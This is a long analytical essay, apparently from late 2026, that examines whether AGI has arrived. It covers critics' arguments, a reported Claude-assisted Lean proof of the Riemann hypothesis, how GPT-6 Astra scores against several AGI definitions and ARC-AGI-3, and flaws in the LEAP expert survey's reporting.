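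The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) thinks no evidence of this kind could support the argument. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, he compares AI to stage magic, which isn't real magic however good the trick, and argues that computers manipulate symbols without grasping what they mean. He also objects that the commentary's definition cannot distinguish intelligence from mimicry, much as defining gold as a yellow metal would fail to exclude pyrite. Feser may be right about meaning, but his argument doesn't establish what AI will be unable to do, because a valid proof still proves the theorem even if the machine that produced it only simulates a mathematician.

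Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects on more practical grounds that it is circular to judge language models by the outward signs of thought, because engineers design them to produce those signs. He makes an exception for code because it either runs or doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same exception should cover mathematical proofs, where the evidence changed a good deal during 2026.

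### The published reply and the Riemann hypothesis

In *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, a preprint replying to the *Nature* commentary, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural researcher Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues mistake good performance on particular tasks for the flexible competence that AGI originally meant. In 2007, for example, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Marcus published a longer version of the reply as *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*.

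Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus distrust benchmarks because each one tests a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and because companies increasingly train their models on similar questions. They cite medical studies in which models still gave accurate answers when key information was missing, but became unstable after minor changes to the questions. They also argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even ones they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

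The critics' best evidence comes from a study in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdicts but used different criteria. When the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models gave confident answers. This is a real weakness, but the researchers found it by observing behaviour, so the two sides disagree more about which behaviour to examine than about whether behaviour counts as evidence.

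Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, but economic effects can lag well behind a capability. They also treat the commentary as relying heavily on the Turing test, although the commentary used that test only as its lowest tier of evidence.

The three critics had a stronger case about mathematics, at least in February. AI had solved some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but they thought it had done so mainly by searching and recombining known techniques. A paper on some of those solutions, quoted at Leiter Reports, conceded that the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems it covered. One sceptic in the same discussion saw no reason to expect original proofs from language models.

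Within months, AI models solved much harder problems. In July, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that an AI model had resolved a problem open since 1939. Anthropic then asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Claude failed, but it raised the known minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6 per cent to 67.2 per cent.

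On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the number of primes up to n is therefore very close to what we would expect if each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, independently of the others. The error is not much larger than the square root of n. The title is ironic, since "stochastic parrot" is a dismissive name for language models, based on the idea that they only recombine their training data and so must fail at anything truly new.

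The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several separate programs checked the steps.

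Nobody had solved the problem before, so no model could have memorised the answer from its training data, which is the usual worry about benchmarks. The result is also hard to reconcile with the claim that models merely recombine what is already known, unless recombination can solve the most famous problem in mathematics. In that case, the claim implies little about what models can't do.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but still denies that AGI has arrived. He stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and argues that AGI would not have needed a human guide. Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, supports part of this. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches in a simplified setting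 and found the right place to apply them, but he writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Claude needed a guide, so it could not yet do this kind of research alone. But that doesn't show that its intelligence is less general than human intelligence, since hardly any human could have proved the hypothesis even with Alpöge's help.

Marcus's argument about the tools is stronger. Lean can check whether each step of a model's proof is valid, and Claude could build on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had written over many years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which did not lead to much outside chess. The comparison is flawed in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software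 and answers questions about law. But the proof is evidence of depth in one field and does not add to the evidence that Claude's abilities are broad.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, drew a far more alarming conclusion. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can be definitely tested, which he thinks includes making better AI. He and Marcus agree that AI improves fastest at work that can be checked, but they disagree about how much that work matters.

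The reply is most persuasive where the answer is hard to check. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes failures that have persisted as models improved. A system that beats people at advanced mathematics may fail at a problem for schoolchildren, or answer a question perfectly but struggle when it is reworded. People's abilities are uneven too, but rarely in this way.

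### What researchers in 2020 would have said

In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026) argues from what people used to expect of AGI, and emphasises the word "general". Earlier landmark systems each did one thing, such as playing Go or predicting the shapes of proteins. Language models turned out to do many things, which surprised even their builders. Sloan dates AGI to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, a single model that, by his account, beat specialised models at a wide range of language tasks.

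He imagines appearing before the researchers who wrote that paper with a laptop connected to the models of 2026. He has no doubt that they would call the models AGI, and he asks why they don't say so now. Others have made the same argument from the viewpoint of 2018, before GPT-2. A researcher then might have expected AGI to reason about new problems, plan, pursue goals and make a reasonable attempt at most human tasks. The coding agents of early 2026 did much of this, though they couldn't do physical work.

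This is the charge that people move the goalposts, replacing each standard AI meets with a harder one. Sloan suspects that this is convenient for AI companies, because they can always say they need a bit more money while the goal keeps moving.

One reply is that the researchers of 2020 had the wrong test, as earlier researchers did with chess. In 1958, the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Deep Blue later showed that a machine could play superb chess and do nothing else, so people were right to drop chess as a test.

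People have learned something similar, though less drastic, from language models. Humans who can write well, program and solve hard mathematical problems can usually learn an office job too. Sloan's researchers would probably have assumed that the models on his laptop could also learn one, but they might have qualified their verdict after a month of using them. Sloan distinguishes the models' "immediate generality" from the "eventual generality" of a diligent human, who can work at an unfamiliar puzzle until they solve it. But Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas language models have a very wide range of abilities, with gaps. The wrong-test reply therefore gives good reason to doubt that they can do any desk job, but much less reason to deny that they are general.

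Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the opposite charge, that people who announce AGI have lowered the standard. Both charges have some basis. A stricter standard is easier to defend if ordinary people meet it and it tests something the old one was supposed to reveal. Reliability in unfamiliar situations meets both conditions, but proving the Riemann hypothesis without help does not.

The term "AGI" adds to the difficulty. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's response to the commentary, objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many people use to mean superintelligence, as Agüera y Arcas complained. It answers the question in their title with yes in one sense and no in another. Duraisamy, who was impressed by the commentary, also qualified his verdict. He called present systems "jagged" because they match experts at some cognitive tasks and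 fail at others, and he thought AGI without that qualification was not far away.

Even a test chosen in advance may not settle the matter. According to Yudkowsky, people had named the Riemann hypothesis more often than any other mathematical problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. In July, the forecast on the site Metaculus was still that it would be solved in the 2040s, and just before the announcement the forecast was 2035. AI proved it years earlier than forecast, but nobody had agreed beforehand that a proof would mean AGI, and Marcus could accept the proof without changing his mind.

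## How current models score against written definitions of AGI

Brockman and Huang announced AGI in September without giving a definition that anyone could apply. Other people had already written definitions that use levels, scores or lists of tasks. GPT-6 Astra is a good example to test against them because they all predate the model, so nobody wrote them to include or exclude it. Astra barely meets one definition and fails another, and nobody has done the testing needed to judge it against most of the others.

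### DeepMind's levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, set out Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which grade a system on performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of literate adults who are fluent in English. Generality is the range of non-physical tasks on which it reaches a given standard. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. The "competent" level starts at the median skilled adult, and above it are expert, "exceptional" (the 99th percentile) and superhuman. A system must reach a level's standard on most tasks to earn that level, so excelling at mathematics alone doesn't raise its grade.

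In September 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at the emerging level. They thought "competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI. They matched the OpenAI Charter's definition with "exceptional AGI", two levels above competent.

Astra is clearly past the emerging level on many tasks, but it is harder to say whether it is competent on most of them. A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a group of AGI researchers, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which lists the scores OpenAI reported. They include 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam. Each score is a percentage of the test's total, whereas DeepMind's levels are defined by percentiles among people. A score of 59.3 per cent could be well above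 or well below what the median professional would get.

Morris and colleagues chose not to propose a benchmark. They left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, because people's abilities are uneven too. They wrote that to show a system has not reached a level, a tester need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. Taken literally, this fits poorly with their allowance for unevenness, because a handful of failures would disqualify a system that passed everything else.

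DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), instead compares AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education, which, as Kahn explains, is easier to match than a sample of skilled adults. But AI must reach the median in all ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. When the framework came out in March, no model could be fully tested, because existing tests for five of the ten faculties were so weak that DeepMind announced a $200,000 contest to build better ones.

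### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human mental abilities based on about a century of test results. Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to be AGI. Anyone can grade a system by hand against the paper's descriptions, using the best tests available at the time instead of a fixed set of questions, so two graders may reach different totals.

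| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

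The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gives only these two scores, so Astra has no official total. But the scoring rules limit how much its best-known results could add to GPT-5's total of 57. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so solving research problems would add nothing. ARC-AGI puzzles come under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 was three points short of full marks. Together, the two results could therefore raise the total to 60 at most.

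The other 40 points are for abilities such as seeing, hearing, reacting quickly, not making up facts and, above all, remembering. One sample question for long-term storage is about the main conflict in a film the user showed the AI last weekend. Astra may well have gained points for vision or working memory, but it would also need full marks for long-term storage to reach 100.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. A system with 90 points but none for storing memories would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score in each area. They also accept that other weightings could be reasonable. Theirs gives speed at simple tasks, including moving a mouse pointer, as much weight as reasoning, which is hard to justify if the aim is to test whether AI can think as well as an educated person.

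### Forrester's verdict

Astra received its most favourable verdict from the technology advisory firm Forrester. In August 2025 Forrester had defined AGI as software that pursues goals on its own in many areas, and that must also be able to learn new skills, work with people and other machines, and make software tools. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages (competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent), with the first arriving between 2026 and 2030.

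Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* finds that Astra has reached the first stage of AGI. Astra passes on tool-building because it wrote software libraries that nobody had specified. It barely passes on learning, because it loses what it learns when the run ends. Collaboration is the weakest of the three. Models can clarify a goal in conversation, though not reliably, and they don't adapt to a colleague's preferences over months.

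This verdict depends a good deal on the first stage being undemanding. Competent AGI, as that stage is called, has to be effective only within a specific domain and under close supervision, although Forrester's definition of AGI calls for autonomous action across domains. The first stage also includes carrying out related tasks over several days, and Forrester offers no evidence that Astra did this. Its evidence for tool-building and learning comes from short puzzle games. Still, Forrester committed to criteria a year in advance and then applied them, which neither Brockman nor Huang did.

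### The ten tasks in the Marcus-Brundage bet

Forrester complains that critics keep moving the standard for AGI towards superintelligence, and its main example is a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed in December 2024 on ten tasks of three grades of difficulty:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, including when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
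- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- **The most proficient people:** with little or no human involvement, write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries; also turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

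If AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Using a separate system for each task would not count, but some tailoring is allowed, perhaps $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work per task.

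Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, on the day of Astra's launch, that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. Marcus is a party to the bet, and the judges may disagree with him. OpenAI reported in July that Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. That result is relevant to the video-game task, but the task covers "almost any new video game". Claude's Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, from November, is relevant to the mathematical task, for which Marcus and Brundage later suggested a test of 20 papers from different fields, with success required on all 20.

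A system that did seven tasks perfectly but could not produce a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery would fall one short of the threshold of eight. To win the bet for Brundage, AI must therefore do at least one thing that hardly any human has ever done, so Forrester's complaint is fair if people use the list as a definition of human-level AI. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which Marcus helped to write, requires no such feat. But Marcus and Brundage agreed only on what eight successes would show. A system that managed seven might still be general, so failing their test is much weaker evidence about generality than passing it.

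### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test covers part of this with turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player must explore, work out how the game behaves, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, explains that the test measures both whether a player finishes and how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public, without regard to their skill at puzzles, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it.

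People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public ones. AI did far worse until recently. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7.

ARC Prize reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on its standard harness and 99.9 per cent on a "provider adapter" that uses OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why memory management affects scores so much. A model of this kind reasons privately before each move. The standard harness discarded that reasoning after the move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted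 the oldest part.

OpenAI changed both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. It kept the private reasoning from one move to the next and turned on "compaction", which summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

Astra's results have a similar pattern. On the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on the reasoning effort ARC Prize allowed, while with the adapter it never fell below 96.7 per cent. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the adapter raised the score from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent, so a fuller record of the game probably helped, in addition to the preserved reasoning. But The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. Nearly the same settings had taken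 Sol only to 38.3 per cent, so most of the difference between the two models' scores must be due to Astra.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need more exploration than people even once it could solve the games.

Later models closed part of the gap on the standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent without the adapter, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher, at 79 per cent, under the standard conditions, Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent with the adapter.

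ARC Prize warned when it launched the test that saturating it would not prove that AGI had arrived. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they lack the complexity of the real world. A perfect score shows that a model can learn small, orderly systems very efficiently, but not how it would cope with office work whose goal is not yet settled.

### What had been tested by September

AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over more than 70 years and concluded that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. ARC Prize had evaluated Astra independently, and OpenAI had reported results in reasoning, computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. But nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. The evidence on Turing's imitation game came only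 from earlier GPT models, as did the evidence on the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't account for.

The evidence on paid work was also incomplete. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks. That leaves open whether Astra meets the standard in OpenAI's Charter. A good GDPval score would have been more relevant to that question than a score on puzzle games, though it wouldn't have settled it.

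| Definition | Date | Standard | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | 2018 | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Undecided; OpenAI reported no GDPval score |
| Morris and colleagues | 2023 | Matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | At least "emerging"; "competent" undecided for lack of a benchmark |
| Marcus and Brundage | December 2024 | Eight of ten tasks, as strong evidence of generality | Not met at launch, by Marcus's count; the bet runs to the end of 2027 |
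| Forrester | August 2025 | First of four stages, "competent" AGI | Barely met |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | October 2025 | 100 points across ten abilities | No official score; GPT-5 had 57 |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | March 2026 | Matches the median adult in all ten faculties | Undecided; five faculties lacked good tests in March |
| ARC Prize | Before Astra | Acquires any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not claimed as AGI, despite 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 |

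Much of the variation comes from how each definition treats uneven ability. Morris and colleagues ask for "most" tasks, so a model could meet their definition despite a weakness that would disqualify it under DeepMind's later framework or the 100-point scale. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that the "G" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. If he is right, people will have to judge generality from a range of results and decide which weaknesses are acceptable.

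### The model, its harness and other models

Whether 62.7 or 99.9 per cent is the right score for Astra depends on what the test is meant to measure. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter is closer to what customers get, because OpenAI's products keep the model's reasoning and OpenAI trains its models to work that way. A person who forgot their thoughts after every move would also play badly, and their score would not be a fair measure of their intelligence.

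A harness can also contain a lot of human ingenuity, though. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition with an open model compressed to run on a single graphics card. Its agents tested guesses about each game in short bursts of moves, and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. The competition had its own limits on hardware and time, so the score doesn't show that the system was better than Astra on the standard harness. But Frieder attributes the result to many design, inference and training choices, which people made with the competition in mind.

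A reasonable rule would count a harness as part of the system if it is used for all kinds of work, and as human help if it was built for one test. Marcus and Brundage made a similar distinction when they allowed some tailoring but ruled out a system designed for a single task. By this rule the provider adapter mostly counts as part of the system, so 99.9 per cent is the better guide to what Astra can do in these games. The software libraries that impressed Forrester call for more caution, because ARC Prize observed them in another set-up, where Astra could run its own code and the human testers had no equivalent.

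People can also easily credit one system with another's results. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society treats this as evidence of what OpenAI was developing, but not that Astra could have found the proof itself. A company with one model that proves theorems and another that understands films doesn't have AGI unless some system can choose which to use and combine their work.

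The most important gap in the evidence on Astra is whether it can learn over weeks or months. Morris and colleagues require AGI to learn new skills, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. Hendrycks and colleagues think current systems' inability to do this is hidden by "capability contortions", such as feeding a model an enormous amount of text to make up for its lack of lasting memory. They expect this to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, whereas Brockman thinks notes already provide much of what lasting memory would. A test could give Astra and a new employee the same unfamiliar work, let both keep notes, and compare how much each improved between the first week and the fourth. The ARC-AGI-3 games are too short to test this, since people spent only about ten minutes on each.

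## Surveys of experts and forecasters

Tests measure what a model can do now, but a date for AGI also depends on how quickly AI will improve and which of its weaknesses will be hard to fix. Nobody can calculate that, so governments and journalists often turn to surveys of many experts, which report the median answer. That answer depends heavily on who responds and how the question is worded.

The effect of wording is clearest in the 2023 survey that the research group AI Impacts ran among authors at leading AI conferences. Its median dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation too, yet the date for occupations was 69 years later. Perhaps the word "tasks" made researchers think of translation and coding, where AI was visibly improving, while "occupations" made them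 think of surgeons and headteachers.

Changes in the technology had a much smaller effect. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for outperforming people at every task was 2061 in results published in 2018, only 14 years later than the 2047 date. They leave open whether researchers were responding to real progress or following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. The 2047 date fits that habit, since it was 24 years away at the time, but the 2061 date was more than 40 years away, which is some evidence that researchers had changed their minds.

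### Who is on the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to avoid some problems with earlier surveys. Most of those had questioned only computer scientists, only once, and their questions were worded too loosely for anyone to check the answers later. FRI sends the same panel five or six questions roughly every month. It plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat some questions.

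*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers 339 experts who took part in the panel's first three waves: 119 specialists in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

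Each question comes with background information, past data where they exist, and usually a rule for deciding the outcome. For a quantity, such as a test score in 2030, panellists give a middle estimate, a low estimate that they think the outcome has a 25 per cent chance of falling below, and a high estimate that they think it has a 25 per cent chance of exceeding. They also explain their reasoning. Experts receive $2,000 for a year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy, which FRI calculates in a way that rewards people for stating their true beliefs. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. The prizes should encourage careful forecasts about 2027, but they can do little to encourage careful forecasts about AGI by 2100, because few panellists will live long enough to receive them.

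### Selection bias

The people who answered the LEAP survey differed from those invited in two ways that probably bias the results in opposite directions. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18 per cent of the people invited but only 8 per cent of respondents, so the panel is short of people who have seen unreleased models. People with ties to effective altruism, which Murphy and colleagues defined broadly to include anyone working on AI safety, made up 14 per cent of those invited but 28 per cent of respondents. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and effort where they do the most good, and many of its members think advanced AI may come soon and be dangerous. One of the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy, has close links to the movement.

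Murphy and colleagues corrected for both imbalances by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of people who were underrepresented. This barely changed the results. The median change across all the experts' forecasts was zero, and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations.

But giving more weight to the lab employees who answered can't recover the views of those who didn't, who may think differently, perhaps because they are busier or know things they can't discuss. The difference in views could be large, since only 3.5 per cent of the industry professionals on FRI's lists took part, compared with about 11 per cent of the policy specialists.

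Weighting also doesn't correct for who becomes an expert. Someone who expects little from AI is less likely to spend a career on it, so a survey could lean towards fast progress even if every AI specialist replied. LEAP's economists offer a partial check, because many of them built their reputations on other subjects. If enthusiasm for AI drove the computer scientists' answers, the two groups should differ, but Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between any of the four groups of experts. Of 408 comparisons, 7.8 per cent were statistically significant, compared with the 5 per cent or so expected by chance. Industry employees were not noticeably more optimistic either. However, a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups of this size, and only about a quarter of the industry group worked at the five leading companies.

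### Experts compared with company leaders

Murphy and colleagues concluded that the median expert expects much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. They quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who predicted in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Altman expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' dates as 2026 to 2029, which doesn't quite fit Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In August 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away, possibly at the lower end, so his range began in 2030.

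Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the panel had answered different questions, so the comparison is indirect. The median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2 per cent between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8 per cent if the recent trend continued. Amodei had suggested that AI could push overall unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. The experts disagreed with him about employment, but that doesn't show what they thought AI would be able to do, because companies might be slow to use it, or might hire more people as AI made them more productive.

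A question about mathematics comes closer to measuring ability. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, or substantially help to solve one, by the end of 2030, and a 60 per cent chance by 2040. The seven problems include the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude have since proved. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter putting the chance at 81 per cent or more and another quarter at 30 per cent or less. Some of the low forecasts had little to do with AI's ability. The prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, and several experts thought this all but ruled out the earlier dates.

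### The error in the 23 per cent figure

The comparison with company leaders relied most on a question about three scenarios for AI in 2030, which Murphy and colleagues called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can write a Pulitzer-quality novel, compress years of research into months or less, and outperform every freelance software engineer. In the report as first published, the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance that the world would be most like the rapid scenario and a 28 per cent chance that it would be most like the slow one.

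FRI had asked panellists "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. They were predicting how a vote would divide, but the report presented their predictions as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. Similarly, predicting that a candidate will win 55 per cent of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55 per cent chance of winning. Yarrow Bouchard, a forum member, noticed the mistake, and another member, the blogger titotal, then explained it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

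The difference can be large. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. She expects 90 per cent of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20 per cent to choose it even if it doesn't. (Both percentages are borrowed from titotal's illustration.) The share she should expect to choose "rapid" is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

so someone who believed in a 23 per cent chance should have answered 36. In reverse, an expert with the same opinion of the panel who answered 23 would think rapid progress only about 4 per cent likely.

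Few panellists probably did this calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what to estimate. One superforecaster admitted that he had misread it. Some people probably gave their own probability of rapid progress while others predicted the vote, so nobody can tell what the average of 23 per cent measures.

FRI accepted the criticism and corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about a vote on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, whereas anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that the question separates a stubborn panellist's own view from what he expects his colleagues to conclude. In reply, titotal argued that a single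 number cannot separate the two, and suggested asking first for each expert's own probability, which was the figure most readers wanted, and then for a prediction of the vote.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by 2030, although forecasters on the site Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. An expert who thought AI would barely improve had no matching scenario to choose, and the range of scenarios may have nudged others towards predicting faster progress.

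The rapid scenario also makes the comparison with company leaders harder because it combines intellectual work with robots that fix plumbing and driverless cars that are 99.9 per cent safer than human drivers. Someone could agree with Amodei about all desk work and still choose "moderate". Karger argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which rest on several kinds of evidence. That is fair for most of them, and the forecasts about jobs and mathematics still suggest that experts expected slower change than company leaders did. But the scenario question was the only one of the three about AI's abilities as a whole.

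### The panel's dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel about AGI by name in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Human performance is measured as of 2025.

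The word "every" makes this a demanding standard. A system that surpassed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but was a mediocre psychotherapist would not meet it. Neither would a system that a company kept for its own use, however capable it was.

A footnote to the same post defines the milestone differently, as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition requires higher performance, because the best person in a field is well above the 90th percentile, but it allows the system to be weak in a few occupations. Panellists probably saw the longer definition, which has the exact thresholds typical of LEAP's questions. If they saw the footnote's version instead, their dates are for a different milestone.

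The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. FRI then asked when this would happen if it happened at all. The median answers were a 25 per cent chance by 2039, a 50 per cent chance by 2050 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The panel's often-quoted date of 2050 therefore leaves out the 20 per cent chance that the panel will not agree this century. Including that chance means multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8.

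| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

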